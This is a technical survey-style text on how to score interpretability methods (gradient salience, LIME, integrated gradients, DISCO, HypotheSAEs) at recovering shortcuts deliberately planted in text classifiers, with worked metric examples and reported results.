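precision@k = planted tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens / k

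They average this over the test texts. For the single-token shortcut k is 1, and for the two harder types it is 2.

When a tool reports exactly as many features as were planted, each wrong report means that one planted feature was missed. False positives and false negatives are then equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are the same, and giving one of them is enough. If the tool in the worked example had to stop at ten reports and seven were correct, all three would be 0.70.

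Precision@k doesn't show how far down the ranking the missed tokens are, so Bastings and colleagues also report *mean rank*, the average depth in the ranking needed to include every planted token. Suppose one method ranks the two tokens of a shortcut first and third, and another ranks them first and fifteenth. Both have a precision@2 of 0.5, but their ranks are 3 and 15. A developer who reads the top five words would see the whole shortcut with the first method and half of it with the second.

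Fixing the length at k also gives the tool information that a developer would not have. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* likewise tells each method how many topics to return. OpenHypBench does not reveal the number of planted mechanisms, so a method also has to determine how many to propose. Methods that propose more have more chances to find a planted mechanism, so the benchmark also compares recall at equal numbers of proposals, up to 25 per dataset. HypAgent had the highest recall at every number of proposals.

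If the tool gives each report a confidence score, the researcher can vary the threshold for including a report. Suppose the eight correct reports in the worked example rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11 by confidence.

| Reports kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
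| 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. As a tool's list of reports gets longer, recall can only stay level or rise, while precision can move either way. If one tool's curve lies above another's throughout, that tool has higher precision at every level of recall. If the curves cross, the better tool depends on how many reports the developer is willing to read.

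A good threshold can remove errors without losing correct reports. In one comparison by Arnaudo and colleagues, a filter for unreliable features cut a list of 32 reports to 21. All 16 planted features remained recoverable, and the share of reports tied to a single planted feature rose from 14 of 32 to 14 of 21. They had fixed the filter's thresholds in advance. A researcher who chose eleven reports because F1 is highest there in the table above would be using knowledge of the planted features to improve the score. The fair way is to choose the threshold on one set of models with planted features and measure F1 on another.

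### Combining several models

A test usually covers more than one model, so the scores have to be combined. Suppose one model has a single planted feature, which the tool finds with its only report. Another has nine, and three of the tool's nine reports are correct. F1 is 1.00 for the first model and 0.33 for the second, so the mean is 0.67. Pooling the counts first gives an F1 of 0.40, because four of the ten reports are correct and four of the ten planted features are found.

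The mean of the per-model scores gives each model equal weight, while pooling the counts gives more weight to models with more features or more reports. A developer who will run the tool on one new model probably cares more about the mean. Someone who wants to know what share of all shortcuts the tool would catch needs pooled recall.

A third way is to average precision and recall separately across models and compute F1 from the averages. This can hide poor results on individual models. If a tool has precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.2 on one model, and precision of 0.2 and recall of 1.0 on another, its F1 is 0.33 on both. But its average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so the F1 computed from them is also 0.6.

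Papers don't always say how they calculated F1, so it is worth checking the reported scores. *Searching for What Matters* lists one method with precision of 0.20, recall of 0.40 and F1 of 0.30. That F1 is the ordinary average of precision and recall, while their harmonic mean is 0.27. The difference matters a little because 0.27 would tie the method with another that it appears to beat.

Small planted sets also leave a lot of uncertainty. For a share p of n planted features, the 95% Wilson interval is

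[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a tool finds 8 of 10 planted features, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from 0.49 to 0.94. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 0.55 to 1.05, but recall can't exceed 1. Even if the tool found all 10 features, the Wilson interval would start at 0.72. For 80 of 100 features, it runs from 0.71 to 0.87.

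The Wilson interval assumes that the tool finds or misses each feature independently. Features in the same model may not be independent, since whatever makes a tool miss one may make it miss the others. OpenHypBench allows for this by resampling whole datasets. It draws 15 datasets at random from the original 15, with repeats allowed, computes the scores, and does this 2,000 times to see how much they vary. Similarly, thousands of test sentences can give a very precise score for one classifier but little evidence of how the tool would do on the next.

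### Clean controls and guessing

In every example so far, the classifier contained a planted feature. A tool that always reports a shortcut can do well on such a test. Testing it on clean controls, which are classifiers with nothing planted, exposes this problem. Recall on a clean control is 0/0, which is undefined, so researchers can only measure false reports, either as the average number per control or as the share of controls on which the tool reports anything. Precision is zero if the tool makes any false report and undefined if it makes none. Software that replaces an undefined score with zero would therefore give the worst possible score to a tool that correctly reported nothing.

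Clean controls also matter because precision depends on how many of the tested models have a planted shortcut. Suppose a tool raises an alarm on 80% of classifiers with a shortcut and 10% of those without one. If a test has equal numbers of each, 89% of the alarms are correct, but if only one classifier in twenty has a shortcut in practice, only 30% of the alarms are correct. The researcher can calculate precision for any mixture, but only after measuring the false alarm rate on clean models.

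A control lacks the planted feature but may have learned other shortcuts. If it was trained on the same film reviews, it may also rely on ratings, and a tool that reports this is correct. The three natural shortcuts in the worked example might well appear in the report on the control too, which would be a reason to test them by editing the texts before counting them as false. But the control never learned the "zeroa" rule, so a report of "zeroa" would suggest that the tool reacts to an odd-looking token in the text rather than to what the classifier does with it.

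Random guessing is another useful baseline. In a text of 20 tokens with one planted token, a random ranking has an expected precision@1 of 0.05, and the planted token's expected rank is 10.5. With two planted tokens, the expected precision@2 is 0.10, and the expected rank of the lower-ranked one is 14. For lists of features, the baseline depends on the number of candidates. If a tool picks 12 features at random from 100 candidates, of which 10 are planted, its expected F1 is 0.11. With only 20 candidates, it is 0.55, so the worked example's 0.73 would be much less impressive.

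A language model's guesses are better than random. Liu and colleagues asked models to propose rules from a description of the task, without any data. The models found some of the planted rules for college admission and shoe sales, presumably because rules such as admitting students with good maths grades are easy to guess. On the voting and personality tasks, they found less than 20% of the planted rules.

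A baseline can also remove only the information that a method is supposed to use. *Explaining Datasets in Words* tested whether a method could recover properties that became more or less common over time in a series of news articles. The method's average overlap F1 was 0.64. It still scored 0.47 when the researchers shuffled the articles to remove the time order, so most of the score did not depend on that order.

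### When the two errors have different costs

Suppose a second tool reports only six features in the worked example, all of them correct. Its precision is 1.00, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.75, slightly higher than the first tool's 0.73. It misses four planted features, while the first tool misses two but makes four false reports. The first tool is therefore the better choice whenever a missed feature does more than twice as much harm as a false report.

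That is likely when a developer is checking a medical or toxicity classifier before release. If a false report takes one hour to check and a missed shortcut causes 20 hours of later work, the first tool's errors take 44 hours to handle and the second's take 80. The comparison changes if every report leads to expensive retraining or to a public accusation that a classifier is biased.

Researchers can build such a preference into the score with a weighted version of F1:

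Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Fβ equals F1 when β = 1, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. With β = 2, the first tool scores 0.77 and the second 0.65, which reverses their order. The choice of β is still somewhat arbitrary, and a developer who can estimate the costs in hours or money is better off comparing those directly.

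## Tests of methods that highlight words in one text

A salience method ranks every token in a text, so it is easy to check how highly it ranks a planted token. Bastings and colleagues tested four families of these methods on the classifiers they had trained with special tokens.

### Four ways to compute a score

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. From these lists, the classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for a label and converts it into a probability. In the formulas below, f is either the logit or the probability for the predicted label, and xᵢ is the embedding of token i.

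The gradient method measures how sensitive the output f is to each token. For every number in the token's embedding, it computes how fast f would change if that number changed slightly. These rates form the gradient, ∇ᵢf(x), which the researcher must reduce to one score for the token. The score can be the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared rates), the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) or the plain average.

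Suppose each word's embedding had only two numbers, and the gradient was (3, −3) for "zeroa" and (1, 1) for "fun". "Zeroa" ranks first by L2 norm (4.2 versus 1.4), but "fun" ranks first by average (1 versus 0) because the 3 and −3 for "zeroa" cancel out.

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products:

scoreᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

The sign of the score indicates whether a token supports the prediction or counts against it. The terms of the score can also cancel. If the embedding of "zeroa" is (1, 1), its score is 3 − 3 = 0, although the classifier is very sensitive to that token.

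Both methods have trouble when the classifier is already certain, because a small change to a decisive token may then have almost no effect. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from an uninformative baseline b, such as a text whose embeddings are all zeros. It moves from the baseline to the real text in m equal steps and averages the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) × Σ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed over k = 1, …, m

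LIME doesn't need gradients. It hides random subsets of the tokens, records the classifier's output for each altered text, and fits a simple sum to the results:

f(altered text) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if token i is in the text and 0 if it is hidden. The weight wᵢ is the token's score. Altered texts closer to the original count more in the fit. If the output drops from 0.9 to 0.2 whenever "zeroa" is missing and hardly changes otherwise, "zeroa" gets a weight of about 0.7.

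### Results on BERT and the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues scored each method by precision@k, which here equals recall and F1. Each range in the table covers results on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. The two-token columns combine the token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
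| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients (mask baseline for BERT, zero for LSTM) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient's L2 norm scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings. The other two settings, both with long film reviews, scored 0.96 for the ordered pair and 0.87 for the token in context. Averaging the same gradient never scored above 0.46. The difference is even larger in mean rank. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader would find the whole shortcut in the first one or two words of the L2 ranking, but would have to read 43 to 74 words of the ranking based on the average.

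The L2 norm did much worse on the LSTM. Its precision was close to 0.5 in all six two-token settings, the score a method gets if it ranks one of the two tokens highly and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward alongside its output. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM than on BERT, where it did poorly in every setting.

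A good result on a single token is also weak evidence that a method will find harder shortcuts, and results can differ greatly between the two harder types. In long film reviews with the LSTM, gradient times input scored 0.81 on the ordered pair but 0.35 on the token in context. LIME found nearly all the single-token shortcuts on BERT, but its precision on the token in context was 0.59 in the Wikipedia comments.

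### Baselines, altered texts and training time

The choice of baseline had a large effect on integrated gradients with BERT. With a baseline of zeros, it had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine settings. The two formulas are identical with one step and a zero baseline, and on BERT even 1,000 steps made no difference. Using the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, as the baseline raised precision on single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71 in short reviews and from 0.59 to 0.99 in long ones. The padding token, which fills unused space in the input, gave a precision of 0.79 for single tokens in short reviews but only 0.14 for ordered pairs.

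The results also depended on whether f was the logit or the probability. With the mask baseline, switching from logits to probabilities lowered precision on single tokens in the Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to about 0.28. The switch made little difference with the L2 norm.

The number of altered texts LIME uses matters most when the original text is long, since there are more tokens to tell apart. Going from 100 altered texts to 1,000 raised its precision on BERT from 0.44 to 0.70 for ordered pairs in long reviews. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 added at most 0.03 in any BERT setting. LIME also did better in most settings when it replaced hidden words with BERT's unknown-word token instead of the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word token appears when BERT is trained on the task, while the mask token never does.

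All of these results come from one run and one checkpoint (a saved state of a model) for each classifier, so retraining could reverse a small difference between two methods, even with many test texts. Hu, Kong and Tu (2023), in *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model for Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification*, give some idea of how much the scores can change. They planted four consecutive tokens and measured the precision of integrated gradients on BERT at several points during training. On short film reviews, precision was 73% after one pass through the training data, 57% after seven and 66% after nine. On sentences labelled for grammatical correctness, it fell from 99.7% after one pass to 86% after nine.

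Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the shortcut first and the meaning of the ordinary text later. If so, part of the decline reflects a real change in what the classifier uses, and counting only the planted tokens as correct would wrongly attribute that part to the method. The gap between the L2 norm and the average on BERT is at least 0.49 in every setting, much larger than these swings, so the choice of checkpoint probably doesn't explain it.

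### Why one test found only 12 to 13%

Pezeshkpour and colleagues got much worse results in the first version of their paper (2021). They added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the training examples, using the same collection of short film reviews as Bastings and colleagues. On BERT, the gradient method ranked the planted word first in 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

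The earlier study averaged the gradient's components to keep their positive and negative signs. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice for the study's low scores, since averaging also did badly in their own test. But in their test it still found a single token in 41 to 43% of short reviews, more than three times as often as in the earlier study, so something else probably contributed to the low scores.

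One possible cause is how the words were planted. "Dragon" went into reviews that were already positive, so the classifier could also use the ordinary words to predict the positive label and may not have needed "dragon" every time. A method that ranked another word first was therefore not necessarily wrong. The special tokens of Bastings and colleagues set the label regardless of the review's sentiment, so this explanation is much less likely to apply to them.

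Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed an alternative that finds the training texts most similar to the one being classified, or those that most influenced its label, and picks out the important words in them. The six variants they tested found "dragon" or "lizard" in 30% to 99% of cases. Unlike ordinary salience methods, this approach can reveal a word that is missing from the text being classified.

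The version published in 2022, which leaves out the dragon-and-lizard test, is the study that planted adjectives, first names and pronouns in film reviews. The 2021 version had already used these planted words in a small user study. Nine graduate students each looked at ten misclassified reviews per tool and tried to name the planted feature. They were right 32% of the time with integrated gradients, 47% with one of the combined methods, and 4% when they saw only influential training texts. They could also type in their own sentences to see how the classifier labelled them. Every student had a tool for every task, so the study doesn't show how many features they would have found by trying sentences alone.

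### Actors' names in GPT-2

The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted are a milder shortcut than a token that always sets the label. Before testing any salience method, they traced how GPT-2 processes these names. They ran the model on a review with a planted name and replaced parts of its internal activity with those recorded when the same review had a neutral name. The prediction changed most when they did this to a few of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the last layers. The output of these heads favoured a label as soon as the model reached the name, before it had processed the rest of the review. With these heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30.

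From this they built a new salience method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the attention heads whose output most strongly favours one label over the other, then adds up their contributions for each token:

HTA scoreᵢ = Σ over selected heads of (attention to token i × label preference in the information read from token i)

HTA needs the model to process the text only once, whereas their version of LIME had to process 3,000 altered copies.

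They compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. Each review appeared once with the planted name, which the classifier had learned to associate with negative reviews, and once with a random name. They used two measures of how well the scores separated the planted names from the random ones. AUROC is the probability that a planted name gets a higher score than a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

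HTA and LIME were about equal on AUROC, and both did better than integrated gradients. But HTA beat LIME on Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two groups' average scores relative to the spread within the groups. A wider gap makes it easier for a developer to choose a threshold from a few examples.

These measures compare names only with other names, so they are hard to compare with precision@k. A planted name could outscore every random name and still rank below "boring" in its own review, so a developer reading the top few words would miss it. HTA may also have had an advantage, since Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying the same kind of shortcut in the same model. They warn that in other cases HTA could highlight a final full stop, because the model may gather information from the whole sentence there.

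### Larger generative models

GPT-2 and BERT are very small by current standards. A developer can also use a much larger generative model as a classifier, for example by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested salience methods on prompts of this kind, using six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

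They wrote prompts in which all but one of the examples fit two different rules. In one task, phrases about liking cities are labeled true and phrases about loving animals are labeled false, so either the verb or the object could determine the label. One example, in which liking an animal is labeled true, shows that the verb determines the label. They added up the salience scores of the tokens in each example and checked whether the decisive example was among the top two. With ten examples, guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They trained the models on each task first and counted only the prompts that a model answered correctly.

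Removing one example at a time and measuring the effect worked best overall, but Ye and colleagues point out that the task almost guarantees this, because no model can solve it without the decisive example. The size of the gradient often did better than integrated gradients, as it had on BERT. But no method worked reliably across tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value in the prompt. On larger models, gradient-based methods generally did worse, while asking the model to name the most informative example worked better.

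In this test, a method must find a whole example instead of a word, so it could fail and still find "zeroa" in a review. But the test is a reason not to assume that the L2 norm's precision of 0.99 on BERT would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

Another test is to delete the highest-ranked tokens and measure how far the model's score falls. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to six generative models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests are unsuitable for large language models, because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it might identify a famous film and predict the verdict even with the critical words deleted. A planted nonsense token such as "zeroa" largely avoids this problem, because no general knowledge links it to a label.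 The paper also warns that artificial inputs can contain hidden patterns of their own, which is a reason to keep the clean control.

### When the inspector doesn't know what to look for

Bastings and colleagues could calculate precision because they knew which token to look for, but a developer inspecting an unfamiliar classifier does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only with images. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the planted signal if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the associated label, and as normal only if it changed fewer than 10%.

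When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the salience methods highlighted it fairly well. They highlighted the blur poorly, even when the researchers knew about it. They also often highlighted the tag in normal models that did not use it. The precision scores of Bastings and colleagues do not measure this error, because they come only from classifiers that had learned the shortcut. The equivalent check for text would be to run the method on a clean control, using reviews that contain "zeroa".

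Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them had been told that the model might rely on a planted signal. Those who had not been told gave a flawed model a median rating of 3 with a salience method and 4 with no explanation, so the highlights made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Those who had been told also gave the flawed model a 3 with the salience method, compared with 4 for a normal model, but their 3 was not significantly different from the rating with no explanation. Only one method led people to reject the flawed model, with a median rating of 2. It tests for a concept the user has named in advance, and it worked only for people who had been told what to look for.

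Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain useful information that people fail to see. They trained a separate classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a flawed or a normal image model. With salience maps from models not used in training, it was correct 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the planted signal, compared with 50% for guessing. But its training data included explanations from 70 flawed models with the same signal. A developer who doesn't know what the flaw is has no such examples, so this result does not solve the original problem.

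Salience methods are easier to defend for text than for images, because a highlighted word is much easier to interpret than a highlighted patch. Someone who sees "zeroa" at the top of several reviews can notice that it is odd without already suspecting a problem. But the inspector has to come across those reviews. If a planted name appears in 0.3% of reviews, as in one of the GPT-2 experiments, a random sample of 100 reviews has only about a 26% chance of including one that contains it.

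Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, reduce the amount of reading by grouping texts with similar highlights. They compute the gradient's L2 norm for each token, keep the five highest-ranked tokens in each text, and cluster the texts with a standard algorithm. They first tested this on short film reviews with a planted two-token shortcut. One of the three groups contained all 227 texts with the shortcut and no others, so its precision and recall were both 1.00.

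They then took 2,500 ordinary film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of which contained a numerical rating. One of five groups had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its most important tokens. Nearly all the reviews in this group contained ratings (precision 0.98), but it included only half of the 245 (recall 0.50), which gives an F1 of 0.66. Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-ranked tokens. The classifier may not have relied on the rating in those reviews, so the low recall doesn't necessarily mean the method failed.

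A developer could read the top words of five groups in a minute and would probably notice the ratings. But Ebert and colleagues didn't test this with people unaware of the shortcut, and other researchers had already found the same pattern by hand. The approach also depends on the shortcut having recognisable words. Bastings and colleagues accept that their results cover only shortcuts made of particular words, and that researchers would have to repeat the test for shortcuts based on sentence structure or on the overlap between two texts.

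## Tests of methods that report rules or written descriptions

Some methods produce one list of rules or descriptions for a whole classifier or dataset, with entries such as "the phrase 'because he's' leads to a negative label" or "mentions hurricanes". A developer who wants to know whether a classifier of film reviews relies on ratings can then read that list instead of the salience scores for thousands of reviews. A list either contains a planted feature or doesn't, so recall for a classifier with two planted features can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, whereas Bastings and colleagues could average precision over thousands of texts. The lists also vary in length, and false reports can easily outnumber correct ones.

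The entries on such a list can be claims about a classifier or about data. Suppose the token "onea" appears only in positive reviews, but the classifier ignores it. Reporting the token should earn full credit for a method that explains the data but count as an error for one that explains the classifier.

Methods that explain data can still help find shortcuts, because a classifier usually learns a shortcut from a pattern in its training data. The developer can test a reported pattern by editing it in some texts and checking whether the classifier's predictions change. The developer can also give the method the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, but the result is still only a correlation.

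### Rules for a trained classifier

*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) explains trained binary classifiers by producing a list of rules, each linking a sequence of words to a label.

The method starts by collecting word sequences that are common in the training texts. For short film reviews, a sequence had to contain at least two words and appear in at least 100 texts. For longer reviews, the minimum was four words and 20 texts.

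DISCO then measures how strongly each sequence s goes with each predicted label y, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(s, y) = log[P(y | s) / P(y)] / −log P(s, y)

Here P(y | s) is the share of texts containing s that the classifier labels y, P(y) is the share of all texts that it labels y, and P(s, y) is the share of all texts that contain s and that it labels y. NPMI is 1 if the sequence and the label always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together.

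Suppose a classifier labels 500 of 1,000 reviews negative, and a phrase appears in 50 reviews, 45 of them labelled negative. The NPMI between the phrase and the negative label is log 1.8 / −log 0.045 = 0.19. If all 50 were labelled negative, the NPMI would still be only 0.23, because 450 other reviews have the negative label without the phrase. A fixed cut-off therefore favours common phrases over rare ones.

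A high NPMI is not enough to show that the classifier uses the phrase. People write "the best movie" in reviews that are positive throughout, so the classifier may be responding to the other words. DISCO therefore inserts each sequence into neutral contexts, which are texts that the classifier finds about equally likely to have either label. It averages the predictions over these altered texts:

P(y | do(s)) ≈ average of P(y | s, c) over neutral contexts c

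The "do" means inserting the sequence into texts instead of selecting texts that already had it. DISCO keeps the rule if the average is above 0.7. With BERT, "because he's" passed this check as a sign of a negative review, though the phrase expresses no opinion.

A rule can pass the check without being a shortcut. "The best movie" would probably pass, but a sentiment classifier is right to respond to it. Zhang and colleagues leave people to decide which rules are shortcuts. They asked four machine-learning developers which rules were bad reasons for a prediction. The developers agreed completely on the rules for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, but no more often than chance on the rules for an LSTM trained on short film reviews.

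The check removed 50 of 67 candidate rules for the short film reviews, but only 3 of 130 for MultiRC. The MultiRC classifier may have relied on nearly all of those sequences, or inserting almost any sequence into a neutral text may have been enough to change its prediction. Inserting random sequences of the same length would help tell these explanations apart.

### DISCO's planted decoys

To measure recall, Zhang and colleagues added decoy phrases to the start of the training texts. In film reviews, "this review is crawled" stood for a positive label and "the following comment is" for a negative one. Other decoys were strings of unrelated words, such as "ike hurricane october precipitation". In MultiRC, "one two three four" stood for true and "ten nine eight seven" for false.

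They varied two properties of the decoys. The contamination rate, the share of training texts that contained a decoy, was 20% or 80%. The bias, the share of those texts that had the decoy's label, was 60% or 90%. For example, if 1,000 texts had a contamination rate of 20% and a bias of 90%, 200 would contain a decoy and 180 of those would have the decoy's label.

A decoy counted as found if DISCO's list contained a rule with that phrase and the right label. When the bias and contamination rate were both high, DISCO found the decoys in every dataset except the short film reviews, and its detection rate on MultiRC was 100%. A high bias helped more than a high contamination rate, which the NPMI formula can explain. The table gives the NPMI of one decoy, assuming its opposite is equally common, the labels are balanced and the classifier reproduces its training labels.

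| Contamination rate | Bias of 60% | Bias of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Raising the bias from 60% to 90% multiplies the NPMI by about four, while raising the contamination rate from 20% to 80% roughly doubles it.

When DISCO misses a decoy at a bias of 60%, it may be correct, because a phrase that matches the label six times out of ten is a weak clue and the classifier may have ignored it. Bastings and colleagues checked separately that their classifiers used the planted tokens. Zhang and colleagues rely on a measure of how faithful DISCO's own rules are, so their evidence that the classifiers learned the decoys depends partly on the method they are testing. Accuracy doesn't establish whether the classifiers learned the decoys either, because their paper reports an 18.8% drop in performance in its abstract but a minimal effect on test performance in its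 results.

The bigger gap is that Zhang and colleagues did not count false reports. Their "retention rate" is the share of decoys found, which is recall. Before they added any decoys, DISCO produced 127 rules for MultiRC. If a list of that length contained both of two planted decoys, recall would be 1.00, but precision against the decoys would be 0.016 and F1 would be 0.03. Many of the other 125 rules might describe real patterns the classifier uses, but a developer can't tell how many do without testing them separately.

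Recall also cannot show whether the neutral contexts help. The step that uses them only removes rules, so DISCO would find at least as many decoys without it. Any benefit would appear in precision. To measure that benefit, researchers could plant phrases that correlate with a label but that the classifier demonstrably ignores, and count how many of them DISCO removes.

The decoys were also easier to find than many natural shortcuts because they were fixed phrases in at least a fifth of the training texts. Eshuijs and colleagues misled GPT-2 with names planted in only 72 reviews, below the 100-text minimum that DISCO used for short reviews. DISCO's experiments covered only consecutive words, so they would also have missed the rule that "zeroa" comes somewhere before "onea".

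### Descriptions of what predicts a label

HypotheSAEs, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, explains data. It works in three steps.

First, an OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding e of 1,536 numbers. HypotheSAEs trains a sparse autoencoder to compress each embedding into a few active latents z and rebuild it from them:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂))

ê = W₂z + b₃

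The network learns the W's and b's. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Training makes the rebuilt embedding ê as close as possible to e. Since each text can use only a few latents, a latent often represents a recognisable property. For the smaller of two Wikipedia tasks, the network had 32 latents, and at most four could be active for each article.

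HypotheSAEs then predicts the label from the latents with a regression that penalises large weights. A stronger penalty sets more weights to exactly zero, so the method adjusts the penalty until the required number of latents have nonzero weights.

For each remaining latent, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and makes three attempts to describe a property that separates them. A smaller model then labels 200 texts according to each description, and HypotheSAEs keeps the description whose labels best separate strong from weak activation.

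The three synthetic tasks use real texts that people had already sorted into topics. The researchers changed only the labels, not the texts. One task is the test on five Wikipedia topics, another is a harder version with the 15 most common topics, and the third uses five topics from a collection of about 21,000 congressional bills. In each task, the methods had to recover the topics from a single combined label.

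The researchers matched descriptions with topics by computing the correlation between every description and every topic over 2,000 held-out texts, then using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The table gives the average overlap F1 of the pairs.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
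| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

According to the paper's abstract, HypotheSAEs leads by at least 0.06 in F1. This is its average lead over BERTopic, the closest competitor. On the bills, the lead is only 0.02. With five topics, raising the F1 of one BERTopic description by 0.10 would close that gap.

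The lead over the other two methods is much larger. NLParam, the method from *Explaining Datasets in Words*, trains a small network to predict the label and then describes the network's units. HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose rules from labelled examples and add new ones when the existing rules give wrong predictions. Both use the label from the start, and here the label combines unrelated topics such as hurricanes and The Simpsons. HypotheSAEs and BERTopic first organise the texts without the label, which probably makes it easier to separate the topics.

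HypotheSAEs may have benefited from the researchers' knowledge of the correct topics. Descriptions based on the texts with the strongest activation were often too narrow, for example "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that activated on European leaders in general. The researchers therefore chose the range of example texts for Wikipedia so that the descriptions would be about as specific as the known topics. A developer looking for an unknown feature couldn't do this. The researchers also set a minimum cluster size for BERTopic, which they describe as a similar decision.

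Increasing the number of Wikipedia topics from five to 15 lowered F1 by 0.11 for HypotheSAEs and by 0.08 for BERTopic. The ten added topics were also smaller, covering 2% of the articles each on average, compared with about 3% for the five main topics, so this test does not separate the effect of the number of topics from the effect of their size.

### How much a description can lose

HypotheSAEs selects latents by how well they predict the label, but a person reads only the descriptions. A poor description might predict the label much less well than its latent does. The paper proves an upper bound on this drop in predictive power.

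Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 when the description fits the text. The label Y is 0 or 1, or any number in between. The paper measures the predictive power of the latent by its separation score:

S(Z) = |average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0|

The score of the description, S(D), has the same form. Precision here is the share of texts fitting the description in which the latent is active, and recall is the share of texts with an active latent that fit the description. Then:

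|S(D) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / the lower of P(Z = 0) and P(D = 0)

Suppose precision is 0.8, recall is 0.9 and the lower of the two inactive rates is 0.95. The description's separation score is then at most 0.2/0.95 = 0.21 below the latent's. If 70% of texts with an active latent and 20% of the others are positive, the latent's score is 0.50 and the description's is at least 0.29.

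If a description has a precision of 0.8, the latent is inactive in a fifth of the texts that fit it. Even if those texts had completely different labels, they could change the average label by at most 0.2. Dividing by the inactive rate accounts for the smaller change among texts that do not fit the description.

An experiment on restaurant reviews supports the idea that more accurate descriptions are better predictors. The researchers wrote ten descriptions for each of 20 latents and compared the most accurate description of each latent with the least accurate. The most accurate set explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the least accurate set explained 61%. The more accurate description predicted ratings better for 17 of the 20 latents.

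The limit is harder to use as a guarantee because HypotheSAEs does not measure the precision that the formula needs. It tests descriptions only on texts that activate the latent, whether strongly or weakly. Suppose a latent is active in 5% of texts, and its description fits 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. The false matches outnumber the correct ones because inactive texts are so much more common. Precision is 0.49 and the possible loss is 0.57, but a sample of active texts would not include any of the false matches.

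### When another difference is more obvious

A method that looks for the best predictor of a label may report something obvious. On restaurant reviews, one of HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses was that low-rated reviews express disappointment with the dining experience, which nearly restates the rating. A developer looking for shortcuts wants to find features other than these obvious ones.

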